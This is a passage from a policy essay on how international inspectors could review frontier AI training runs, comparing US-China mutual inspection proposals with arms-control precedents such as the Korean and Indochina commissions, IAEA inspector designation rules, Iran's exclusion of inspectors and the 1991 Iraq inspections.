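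The prisoner commission is the closest comparison to the Supervisory Commission because it worked at the same time and place and included the same four states. It took charge of prisoners of war who did not want to go home, while officials from their home countries tried to change their minds. India also supplied about 6,000 troops to guard the camps, so the commission did not need a host's permission to enter them.

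This commission's fifth member made it possible to reach decisions, but the losing side did not have to accept them. The head of the Czechoslovak delegation reported that he and the Poles had defeated a Swedish and Swiss proposal on how to conduct the interviews, after 27 rounds of voting. In November the prisoners refused to attend any more interviews, and the Indian chairman, General K. S. Thimayya, announced the end of the process. Sweden and Switzerland supported him this time, while Poland and Czechoslovakia called his decision illegal. According to Milada Polišenská's paper in Hays and Polišenská, Sweden and Switzerland rejected the final report and wrote their own.

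The 1954 Geneva agreements set up separate commissions for Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, each with a Western member, a Communist member and India in the chair. India's vote usually decided disagreements in Vietnam, and it did not always side with the same member. In June 1962 India and Canada reported, with Poland dissenting, that North Vietnam was sending armed men and weapons into the South and that the United States and South Vietnam had broken the agreement by building up American military aid and personnel. In February 1965 India sided with Poland in a report on the bombing of North Vietnam, and Canada dissented.

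The Indochina commission's 1962 report criticised both sides, which was an improvement on the commission in Korea, whose members could not agree on what happened at a single airfield. But the report had no visible effect. The number of American military personnel in South Vietnam rose from about 3,000 at the end of 1961 to about 11,000 a year later, and North Vietnam kept sending men south. The commission could only pass its findings to the governments that had attended the Geneva conference, and those governments were as divided as its members.

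The members also did more than inspect. In 1964 and 1965 the Canadian commissioner, Blair Seaborn, carried American warnings to Hanoi, and Washington received his impressions of North Vietnam's leaders in return. This was diplomacy, not theft, but Hanoi had admitted him as a member of a supervisory body. An AI developer might well wonder which government would receive a Canadian reviewer's impressions.

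Because India held the deciding vote, its own foreign policy also became a problem. In January 1972 India raised its mission in Hanoi to an embassy but kept a lower-ranking one in Saigon. South Vietnam stopped renewing Indian members' visas, and the commission moved its headquarters to Hanoi later that year. An AI review body that relied on one neutral chair could lose that chair in the same way. Choosing each review's chair by lot from a larger group that both powers had already accepted would reduce this risk.

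When the United States and North Vietnam agreed a ceasefire in January 1973, they returned to a commission with an even number of member countries. It had a staff of 1,160 and no permanent chair, and it could report only by unanimous agreement. Countries that disagreed could send their views to the parties, but these did not count as the commission's reports. Hungary and Poland regularly blocked findings against the Communist side. Canada, which had expected this, publicised the violations and the obstruction itself, then withdrew at the end of July. Iran took its place, and the commission remained until North Vietnam won the war in April 1975.

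## Could the United States and China inspect each other directly?

In Korea, the UN Command first wanted each side to inspect the other, and it accepted neutral inspectors only after North Korea and China refused. Two recent proposals for AI return to mutual inspection, with American reviewers entering Chinese developers' sites and Chinese reviewers entering American ones. This would ease the hiring problem, because most people who have worked on frontier training runs live in one of the two countries, but every reviewer would come from the inspected country's rival.

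### Two proposals that rely on rival reviewers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, has drafted a treaty that would use American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and leave those below 10^22 alone. A developer planning a run between the two limits would first report all its training code and data to the treaty's technical body. An American and a Chinese inspector at the training site would then both have to approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes, so each government would have a veto.

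This rule would apply in every member state. A French developer would need American and Chinese signatures, but no French inspector would sign for anyone else's run. Scher and colleagues believe the United States and China will insist on verification based on their own analysis, so other countries' inspectors could not replace theirs.

The draft bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices off the site. But another article requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates to both governments, unfiltered, so the ban protects less than it seems to. Developers could limit what reaches the governments by showing code and data only at the site, which the draft allows.

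Inspections under the draft would also put fewer valuable secrets at risk than a review of frontier runs would. The trillion-weight run described earlier would use 300 times as much computation as the draft's upper limit allows, and even Switzerland's Apertus would use six times as much. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, could reach the lower limit in about a week. Inspectors would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and the draft bans most research into better ones. A Chinese inspector would therefore find few new methods in American code, and Chinese developers could not lawfully use them to train a larger model. A body that licensed frontier runs while methods kept improving would have neither safeguard. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their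 plan, even though it has both safeguards.

The other proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, would give inspectors far more access. Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose it in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* as a way to enforce an agreed slowdown, for example one that stops AI systems from doing AI research on their own or limits the later phase of training. Inspectors from both countries would work in developers' offices and data centres and question employees. They would also have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing.

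Much of this would need no new equipment. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments and of the jobs sent to their chips. A company would mainly have to give inspectors permission to read these records. The inspectors could see everything the company's head of security sees, but could not change anything.

Constant presence has an advantage over occasional visits because inspectors who sit beside the engineers might notice a forbidden training run on its first day. As Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, a regime that finds such a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

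Both plans would probably create commercial conflicts of interest as well. Few government employees can evaluate a frontier training run, so Washington and Beijing would have to borrow engineers from their own AI developers, and an engineer on leave from OpenAI might review Alibaba's code.

### Do the secrets escape anyway?

Choussat and Khoja accept that their plan would make developers transparent to a rival state, but argue that this would change little because any country that raced ahead would soon lose its methods to its rival anyway. Engineers change jobs, publish research and describe breakthroughs in company chat channels. If a developer closed those gaps, a determined state could still bribe or threaten an employee, break into the network or tamper with hardware before delivery.

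Much of this is plausible, but the conclusion holds only if secrets would leak almost as quickly and fully without inspectors as with them.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from an American research organisation, responds to a similar argument that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques sooner or later, but a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress accelerates. In the earlier example, a reviewer who passed on a quarter of a developer's methods five months early gave her country the equivalent of about 12% more computing power. An inspector with access to the whole laboratory might pass on all of them, the equivalent of 58% more (3^(5/12) ≈ 1.58). If methods improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, getting all of them five months early would be equivalent to having 2.6 times as much computing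 power.

A slowdown would reduce these figures, since a method is worth less when neither side may use it fully. But the reduction would last only as long as the agreement. If the agreement collapsed, the country that had been behind would start the new race with the leader's methods.

Inspectors would also learn more than thieves usually do, because they could ask engineers why they abandoned an approach. Someone who copies a folder gets only what is in it, which may be out of date. Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors use the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search its records for violations. The same tools could summarise a year of failed experiments on one page, which an inspector could memorise. A host could log every question put to the agents and block some, but that would limit the access that makes the plan attractive.

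It is hard to say how much already leaks. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months despite all the routes that Choussat and Khoja list. That might mean that many methods stay secret, or only that Chinese developers have fewer chips.

A developer can respond to theft by tightening its security, and prosecutors can charge the thief, as they charged Linwei Ding over the files he took from Google. But prosecutors would have no such case against an inspector who merely remembered what a treaty entitled her to read.

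A treaty would also stop a developer from shutting inspectors out if it later got better at protecting its secrets. The United States would have to change its export law or grant an exception, because showing controlled technology to a Chinese inspector counts as exporting it to China. But the host would at least know the inspectors' names and what they had opened, which it rarely knows about spies.

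Classified projects are the hardest case. In the online discussion of the essay, one reader objected that national security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology, and that inspectors would never see a classified site. A defender of the plan replied that chip factories are hard to hide, so each side could estimate how many chips the other had and where they were. If a government refused to open a site, its rival could punish the refusal, or even sabotage the site, without knowing what the chips were doing. The defender compared this to how states treat uranium enrichment plants.

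Counting chips would probably reveal most large sites. The comparison with uranium enrichment is weaker, because Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed its plants, whereas the United States and China both have them. Both also have lawful military uses for AI, so refusing to admit inspectors would be poor evidence of cheating. As a concession, the MIRI draft allows more automated checks and gives foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites, although Scher and colleagues admit that states may find unequal treatment unfair.

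### What American and Soviet inspectors saw

Choussat and Khoja argue that if inspectors could count warheads in Siberia and North Dakota, they could check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. Rivals have inspected each other for long periods, but they usually saw much less than they would under Whole-Lab Inspection.

Under the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both groups watched the gates, where they could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray some of them, but they could not enter the factories.

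Even this arrangement caused trouble. The Votkinsk plant still made a permitted long-range missile that partly resembled the banned SS-20, so the Americans used an X-ray machine to tell them apart. In March 1990 the Soviets sent several missiles out unscanned because the two governments disagreed about how the machine should operate, though they later settled the dispute.

New START, a US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, the hosts opened its nose to show the warheads under covers, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic halted them in March 2020. In 2022 Russia refused to resume them, partly because sanctions and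 visa rules made it hard for its inspectors to travel. It suspended its participation the next year, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Such arrangements worked well while they lasted. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in verifying the INF Treaty, the 1991 START treaty or its successor, New START. The verification systems caught the few known attempts at serious violations. But the inspectors deserve only part of the credit, because both countries also used satellites and presumably spies. After the resident inspectors had gone home, American intelligence detected the Russian cruise missile that violated the INF Treaty.

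### Why reading code reveals more than counting missiles

Inspectors who count the warheads on a missile learn one number, which the host has already declared. Covers hide the warheads' design, and the count does not help anyone build one. But a reviewer checking training code for forbidden or dangerous techniques has to read and understand the code, so she learns the methods it uses.

Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses. In later work with Tristan Volpe, Vaynman compared missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and easy to recognize, so a satellite can find it. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors must enter a plant full of commercial secrets to find out which. A cluster of AI chips is as easy to find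 as a silo, but its use is as hard to determine as a fermenter's, since the same machines may serve customers, researchers and the military.

Counting chips is therefore the closest equivalent to counting missiles, and the United States and China could probably count each other's chips at tolerable risk. Daley notes that even a chip count could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power. But the risk rises steeply once the review body wants to know whether a run is dangerous as well as how large it is. Baker is fairly optimistic about AI treaties, but only if engineers first develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them.

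Missile treaties sometimes required more than counting. Under START, each side gave the other almost all the measurements its missiles transmitted during test flights, and any equipment needed to read them. The measurements showed how well the missiles performed, but both countries had been building long-range missiles for more than thirty years, so neither needed the other's data to learn how to build them. A developer seven months behind in AI has much more to gain from seeing the leader's work.

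### Argentina and Brazil

Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s through the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Most of the inspectors keep their jobs at home and work for ABACC only on particular missions, so the arrangement combines mutual inspection with a permanent institution. The IAEA also inspects the plants, which gives the rest of the world a reason to believe the results.

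Argentina and Brazil exchanged presidential visits before they began inspections. In 1987 Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, invited his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, to a uranium enrichment plant that Argentina had built in secret. Sarney returned the invitation the following year. The two countries signed the formal agreement in 1991, after both had replaced military governments with civilian ones.

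Brazil still kept its most valuable secret, the design of the centrifuges it had developed to enrich uranium. Argentina had used a different process. Brazil hid the centrifuges behind panels, and after a dispute with the IAEA in 2004, inspectors settled for limited views of the surrounding equipment and checks on the uranium going in and out. This was enough because they needed to know how much uranium the plant had enriched, which they could measure without seeing the machines. A reviewer trying to predict what an AI model will be able to do has no such simple measurement.

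In October 2026, news outlets reported that the United States and China had discussed letting each other's officials visit nuclear sites, including American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. China raised the idea first, according to a source in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for the visits amid concern about China's growing arsenal. A guided visit is much less than an inspection, but the talks suggest that neither government rules out letting the other's officials into sensitive sites. Their AI talks are less ambitious. The proposal described in TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) would not require either side to open a laboratory.

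### What sixty years of treaties can show

Treaties between two states have nearly always relied on the states' own inspectors. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, sorted 99 verification mechanisms from 31 arms control agreements by who does the inspecting. They used an Uppsala University database covering 1959 to 2015. The table gives their results, with some numbers calculated from their percentages.

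| Mechanisms | Party-on-party | Institutional body | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In bilateral agreements | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| In multilateral agreements | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| All | 78 | 21 | 99 |
| Of all these, for challenge inspections | 4 | 9 | 13 |

In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a site because someone suspects cheating there. Institutional bodies run only about a fifth of all the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections. Chennery and colleagues infer that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are hostile. That may be right, since a government accused of cheating might admit an international official more readily than an officer from the country accusing it. But challenge inspections also appear mainly in multilateral treaties, which use institutions for many other tasks, so the pattern may reflect the number of members more than hostility.

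The counts describe what treaties provide for and don't measure whether the inspections worked. A mechanism counts the same whether inspectors used it hundreds of times or never, as with challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. One treaty can also contain many mechanisms, so a few American–Soviet agreements may account for a large share of the 58.

The data also omit agreements that governments never reached. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. They disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which most needed on-site inspection. Daley uses this episode to show that governments, not technical experts, decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. A study of signed treaties can't show how often fear of spying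 prevents an agreement, which is the main danger for AI.

Two teams used the same database but made different recommendations. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral arrangements for overseeing laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges will not be enough and want a new organisation with its own inspectors. They would have unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, because states are reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful protector. The teams disagree less than these recommendations suggest, because the first is mainly advising on near-term agreements and the second on a treaty with many members.

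### Does anyone propose reviewers from third states?

Few published proposals seem to reserve AI inspections for people from third states, and none of the plans discussed here does. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a neutral secretariat because governments would find it harder to dismiss its findings as political. It would be neutral because it worked for all the members, and it could employ Americans and Chinese. Brundage's highly international inspectorate could also employ both. Daley suggests a technical secretariat governed jointly by the United States and China. It would receive narrowly defined records of chip use and ask for managed access when something looked wrong.

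Another proposal would probably lead to an even less neutral inspectorate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an international agency that would inspect the largest data centres without undermining trade secrets. The serious obstacles include hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger over chip export controls and Western fear of Chinese espionage, so the paper concludes that an agency of American allies without China is more likely. China would have little reason to believe that agency's findings about an American developer.

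Researchers from both countries have also started to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. An inspector's nationality probably matters most for oversight, because technical proofs and checks built into infrastructure should leave less for a person to read.

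The MIRI draft has one provision that could bring in inspectors from third states. Both the country under suspicion and the country that requested a challenge inspection must approve the inspectors, and the technical body would help keep lists of acceptable names. Both countries might accept an inspector from Switzerland or Kazakhstan more readily than an American or Chinese one. But the inspection would first need the unanimous consent of the treaty's executive council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites before anyone chose a team.

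## What rules do existing inspectorates have on inspectors' nationality?

The MIRI draft would let an accused state approve its inspectors by name, and older treaties do something similar. Before inspectors can work in a country, the inspectorate sends their names to the government and waits for objections, a procedure called designation. The systems for nuclear safeguards, chemical weapons and nuclear tests all let a government refuse an inspector without giving a reason. None has a general ban on citizens of the great powers.

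### How a government accepts or refuses an inspector

Most states without nuclear weapons have safeguards agreements based on a model text from the IAEA. Under that text, the agency's director general writes to the government with the proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The government has 30 days to answer. If it accepts, the director general may designate the person for that country. If it objects, the agency must propose someone else. The government can also withdraw its acceptance at any time.

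The only check applies to repeated refusals that would impede inspections. The director general can refer these to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors "with a view to appropriate action", which the model text does not define. The Board cannot force a country to admit a particular inspector, but it can call on the government to cooperate. If the agency can no longer verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, the Board can report this to the UN Security Council.

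The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* give governments less room to refuse inspectors. The OPCW's secretariat sends every member a list of its proposed inspectors, with their names, nationalities, ranks and experience. If a government doesn't object within 30 days of acknowledging the list, it has accepted everyone on it. It can object to an inspector later, but the objection takes 30 days to come into effect, and the government can't seek to remove anyone from an inspection team once it has received notice of that inspection. It must also accept enough inspectors to allow for rotation. If refusals hamper the work, the director-general must refer the matter to the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body. Inspectors refused by one country can still work in others.

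The notice of an inspection names the inspectors, so without the ban on late objections a government could reject them after learning who was coming. The IAEA's notice also names them, usually a day or a week ahead, but the agency's model text does not stop a government from withdrawing its acceptance of an inspector at that point.

The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty follows the chemical rules closely, according to the article-by-article analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspections*. The main difference is that governments can nominate inspectors themselves. A government can also remove its own nominee by declaring that the person can no longer do the job, so it might remove an inspector who annoys its officials. The treaty is not in force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it, and inspectors have used the procedures only in exercises.

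| | IAEA model agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes inspectors | Director general | Secretariat | Governments and director-general |
| No answer within 30 days | Not acceptance | Acceptance | Acceptance |
| Later objection takes effect | No waiting period | After 30 days | After 30 days |
| Objection after notice of an inspection | Possible | Barred | Barred |
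| Visas | "As quickly as possible" | Within 30 days, valid for two years | Within 48 hours of applying |
| Nationals barred from the team | None | In challenge inspections, those of the accusing and accused states | Those of the accusing and accused states |

Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider access, a state that does not object to a proposed inspector within three months counts as accepting them. The protocol applies only in states that have adopted it.

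### Why the accuser's citizens stay at home

Only the last row of the table concerns nationality itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the director-general picks the team from a special list, drawn from as wide a range of countries as possible. The team may not include a citizen of the state that asked for the inspection or of the state being inspected. The test ban treaty has the same rule for all its on-site inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis, the reason is to ensure objectivity and avoid "even the appearance of favoritism".

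The accusing state may still send an observer. Under the test ban treaty, that state can choose one of its own citizens from the list of inspectors, but the inspected state has 12 hours to refuse.

This rule would do little to protect AI secrets. If the United States accused Alibaba of an illegal training run, neither Americans nor Chinese could join the team. But if Japan made the accusation, an American could join unless China had already refused that person. Ordinary licensing involves no accusation, so the rule would bar only reviewers from the developer's own country. A Californian developer could not have American reviewers, who worry it least, but could still be assigned Chinese ones. No real inspection has yet tested the rule.

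### How Iran has used its right to refuse

Iran has repeatedly kept out inspectors from particular countries by using its right to refuse individual inspectors. In January 2007, a month after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, it barred 38 IAEA inspectors, reportedly from countries that had pushed for the sanctions. In 2010 it barred two more, whom it accused of filing a false report about missing laboratory equipment. The IAEA stood by the report.

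In the 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, including the United States and China, Iran agreed to raise the number of designated IAEA inspectors to between 130 and 150 and to "generally allow" inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. The clause did not cover Americans, because the United States and Iran had broken off relations in 1980, and the White House confirmed that no Americans would take part. The United States accepted this and relied on the IAEA's findings until it left the deal in 2018. This is the best precedent for a leading power trusting inspections that exclude its own citizens, although American intelligence was also watching Iran. In an AI agreement, the same clause would not keep American inspectors out of China or Chinese inspectors out of the United States, because the two countries have diplomatic relations, but it might keep Taiwanese engineers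 out of China.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, having already removed another. Iran's foreign ministry called this retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to AFP's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Diplomats told reporters that these were eight French and German inspectors.

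The agency's director general, Grossi (2023), responded the same day in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*. He wrote that the inspectors had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" and made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. He condemned the decision but accepted that the safeguards agreement formally allowed it. In November he called the decision a "very serious blow", as quoted in Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

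Iran later said, in a statement reprinted in *Tehran* (2025), that 125 inspectors were still designated and that removing a few people was a sovereign right. Both sides may be correct. The eight inspectors removed were about 6% of the original 133, but they could also have been a third of a core group of about 24. A government can therefore accept nearly all inspectors and still cripple the most technical part of the work. This would be even easier in AI, where very few reviewers would have experience of frontier training runs.

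Nobody knows what the eight inspectors would have found, so it is hard to measure what the agency missed without them. Iran had also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, which denied the agency access to many sites regardless of whom it sent.

The procedure for repeated refusals achieved little, and by late 2024 acceptance of inspectors had become something to bargain over. The Board took no action at its November 2023 meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. The following June it called on Iran to reverse the decision, and Iran replied that its position "will remain as it is". The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that Grossi visited Tehran in mid-November 2024 and won a preliminary agreement that Iran would consider four additional experienced inspectors, and that the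 Board passed another critical resolution a week later. The agency formally proposed the four on December 12, and Iran refused them four days later, citing events before the Board's meeting.

The dispute over names soon mattered much less. On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, mainly over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. Iran suspended cooperation in July, agreed on new inspection procedures in September and cancelled them in November, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

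Since the first attacks, Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only inspections in the most recent quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA therefore cannot say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% is. Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American military threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

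Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed that the agency must keep its work confidential. A reward that size could tempt an inspector from any country, so a rule on nationality would not remove the risk. The agency also found conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). A developer that knew a review team's questions could tidy its records before the team arrived.

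### What American and Chinese law would add

When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it debated a draft condition that would have made the president reject all inspectors from countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism or had found to be violating US non-proliferation laws. Opponents warned that those countries would reject American inspectors in return, and the Senate struck out the condition by 56 votes to 44.

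The law that Congress passed the next year to implement the treaty has the president assess inspectors individually. In deciding whether to object to an inspector, the president must give "great weight" to a reasonable belief that the person has links to terrorism, has committed a serious crime or would put national security or the economy at risk. No court can review an objection. The law also bars chemical samples from leaving the country for analysis and lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If a similar law covered AI, the president could accept every reviewer on the list and still refuse them access to a laboratory on national security grounds.

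Export rules apply even when nobody objects to the reviewer. The Commerce Department's "deemed exports" rule, which governs disclosures to foreign nationals, covers source code that a visitor reads, methods that an engineer explains aloud and equipment that a visitor studies. A Chinese reviewer's access therefore depends on which training details need a licence for China.

Most of them probably do not need a licence today. Ordinary training code and methods are not on the department's control list, and companies can usually share unlisted technology with Chinese citizens, which is one reason American laboratories can employ so many of them. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would have covered the trillion-weight run described earlier. But in May the Trump administration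 announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

A reviewer who studied a developer's own chip designs, rather than just counting chips, might still trigger the rule, because much of the technology for designing and making advanced chips is controlled. The department also keeps a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive almost any American technology. It added Z.AI, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, so an engineer on leave from Z.AI could cause legal trouble that another Chinese reviewer would not. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, so an administration that disliked a review could obstruct it within days.

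US export law has no general exemption for international inspectors. The Commerce Department has a licence exception for official inspections by the IAEA and under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it is limited and would not cover a new AI body. Military technology, which the State Department controls, needs separate permission. Diplomatic immunity would not help, because it protects the inspector, while export law binds the company that shows her the technology. An AI treaty would need its own exception, which should also cover reviewers from neutral states, since companies need a licence to show them some technology.

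China's Export Control Law of 2020 similarly covers Chinese companies and citizens who provide controlled technology to foreigners, and a separate government catalogue restricts exports of some AI techniques, such as personalised recommendation. An American reviewer in Hangzhou might therefore need the Chinese government's permission to see a developer's methods, even after it had individually approved her as a reviewer.

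### The UN's scientific panel

The closest existing rule in AI is the nationality quota on the UN's scientific panel on AI. When the General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, it allowed no more than two of the 40 members to share a nationality or an affiliation. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The members the Assembly appointed in February 2026 included two Americans and two Chinese. The United States still voted against the appointments, which passed 117 to 2.

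The panel is a weak precedent for review teams because its members assess published evidence, so a Chinese member doesn't learn an American developer's secrets. The nationality limit spreads influence among countries, but it also holds the two leading AI powers to a combined tenth of the seats, although they produce most of the notable models. Under the same 5% limit, a body with 60 reviewers could hire at most three Americans and three Chinese. The limit on affiliation may be more useful, since it would also stop one company's former staff from dominating the body.

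### Four possible rules and how governments could abuse them

An AI review body could let governments refuse individual inspectors, exclude whole nationalities, set nationality quotas or have no rule on nationality. Governments will probably insist on being able to refuse individuals, whatever else they agree on.

Iran's record shows how they could abuse that right. A government could reject the reviewers who ask the hardest questions, or withhold its consent until it gets something in return. In the middle case described earlier, the body has 30 specialists with frontier experience and sends three to each run for 40 days. If 25 of the year's 40 runs were American, reviewing them would occupy about 19 specialists. Washington could cause delays by refusing 12 of the 30, which would leave only 18, and it could still truthfully say it had accepted most of them.

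The chemical weapons rules suggest some remedies, such as treating silence as consent and barring objections once a review has been announced. An AI treaty could also limit each government's refusals and require it to accept a minimum number of reviewers. That minimum would need to apply to specialists, because a minimum for all reviewers would not have helped the IAEA in 2023. Licensing provides another check, because a developer that needs approval cannot start its training run until its government accepts a team. Iran, by contrast, could keep enriching uranium after it had turned inspectors away. Even with licensing, a government might use its refusals to get a lenient team.

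None of the three treaties gives the rival government a similar right. Under such rules, China could not object to a reviewer whom it thought too friendly to OpenAI, because only the inspected state can refuse. If reviewers had to be acceptable to both powers, both would need a veto. If each government independently refused a third of the candidates, the body would have to start with about 68 specialists to end up with 30.

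Excluding whole nationalities is simpler, and it spares individuals the implication that they are spies. But governments can get around a ban by recruiting someone with a different passport or, where only the accuser's citizens are barred, by asking an ally to make the accusation. Once a treaty accepts citizenship as grounds for exclusion, a government may also demand the exclusion of its rival's allies, people born in the rival country or members of the San Francisco Declaration. Senators who opposed a ban also saw that the other side could retaliate, and each power would then lose its best means of checking the other.

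With quotas, governments may treat the places as their own and fill them with loyal officials. A limit of three Americans would then make matters worse, because the US government would care a great deal about who the three were. The body could prevent some of this by choosing its own staff and refusing nominations. A quota for the whole body also doesn't limit how many reviewers of one nationality serve on the same team. Without a separate rule for assignments, all three Chinese reviewers could end up reviewing the same Californian developer.

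Having no nationality rule lets the body hire the best people, but governments would still find ways to choose among them. They could delay visas, withhold export licences or make border crossings unpleasant without formally refusing anyone. Formal refusals at least leave a record, so a review body could publish how many people each government had turned away and how many of them were specialists. Other members could then see a pattern like Iran's before the core group of reviewers was gone.

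## How have weapons inspections handled knowledge that only a few states had?

Rules on nationality did not settle who could see a bomb design. In the 1990s, the people best able to recognise a nuclear weapons programme came largely from states that already had nuclear weapons. Showing a design to anyone else risked helping another state build a bomb. Sharing designs is also a legal problem, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids its five recognised weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) from helping others make nuclear weapons.

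### How inspectors recognised Iraq's enrichment plant

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year, but their main skill was accounting for nuclear material. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes how governments lent specialists in enrichment and weapons to the first team, which had 35 members and arrived in May. Davis and Kay, who both served as inspectors, write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the five nuclear-weapon states nominated such experts.

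A uranium bomb needs a much higher proportion of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. The team expected to find centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas. Iraq had relied mainly on calutrons, machines that American scientists developed for the wartime Manhattan Project. A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 atoms more sharply, so the machine can collect them separately. The United States abandoned the method once it had a better one, and most experts thought calutrons were obsolete.

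At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, the inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply and many identical electrical cabinets, although Iraq said the site made transformers. Davis and Kay describe an 80 by 120 metre main hall and 132 one-megawatt transformers in the buildings beside it. The inspectors could rule out centrifuges but could not yet say what the hall was for.

The answer came over the next few weeks. A defector who fled Iraq during the first visit said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic project. Reconnaissance photographs showed crews digging up and moving large discs, which turned out to be parts of magnets. Thorne also reports that experts from the Manhattan Project's calutron programme studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya.

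One of these experts was probably John Googin, a chemist who had started work in 1944 at Y-12, the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where calutrons enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. According to a profile by Y-12, he quickly identified the Iraqi sites from photographs and inspection data, and missiles then destroyed every one of them. That seems to conflict with Davis and Kay's account, in which air raids destroyed Tarmiya and its twin at Ash Sharqat during the war, before any inspector arrived. The profile is a tribute, so it may also exaggerate Googin's part in the discovery.

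On June 28 the second team arrived unannounced at a military compound near Fallujah. Inspectors on a water tower saw about 100 trucks leaving through the desert, and colleagues drove round the compound and photographed the equipment the trucks were carrying. Iraq declared its enrichment programmes on July 7. Tarmiya could have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year if all 70 planned machines had worked as designed, but only eight were running when the war began.

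### Would a team without those specialists have missed it?

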